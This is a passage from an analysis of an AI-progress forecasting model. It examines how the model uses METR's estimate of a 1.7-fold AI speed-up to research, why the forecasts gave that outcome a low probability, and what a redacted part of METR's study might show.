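Readers can mostly tell measurement from projection here. The post makes clear that the conclusion depends on METR being right, and the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The dates differ by more than a year, partly because the methods use somewhat different data and not only because they make different assumptions about which trends will continue. Still, a reader who rejects one of those assumptions can see which date to discard.

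The distinction weakens in the full model. Keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 times treats that number as an observation, although it combines an uncertain estimate with a guess. If AI's share were still 80 per cent, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2 at 1.3 times the old pace, and by 2.6 at 3 times the old pace. A forecast based on METR's whole range would therefore be less certain than one based on 1.7 alone. The team partly address this by also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, which leads to later dates.

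Even under the most aggressive forecaster's assumptions, their August forecasts gave a probability below 4 per cent to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. A miss that large could mean that the pace changed faster than anyone on the team expected, or that METR's figures are too high. Lifland and colleagues examined several ways their model might have been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Some of the evidence that could help decide between these explanations is in the part of METR's study that Anthropic redacted.
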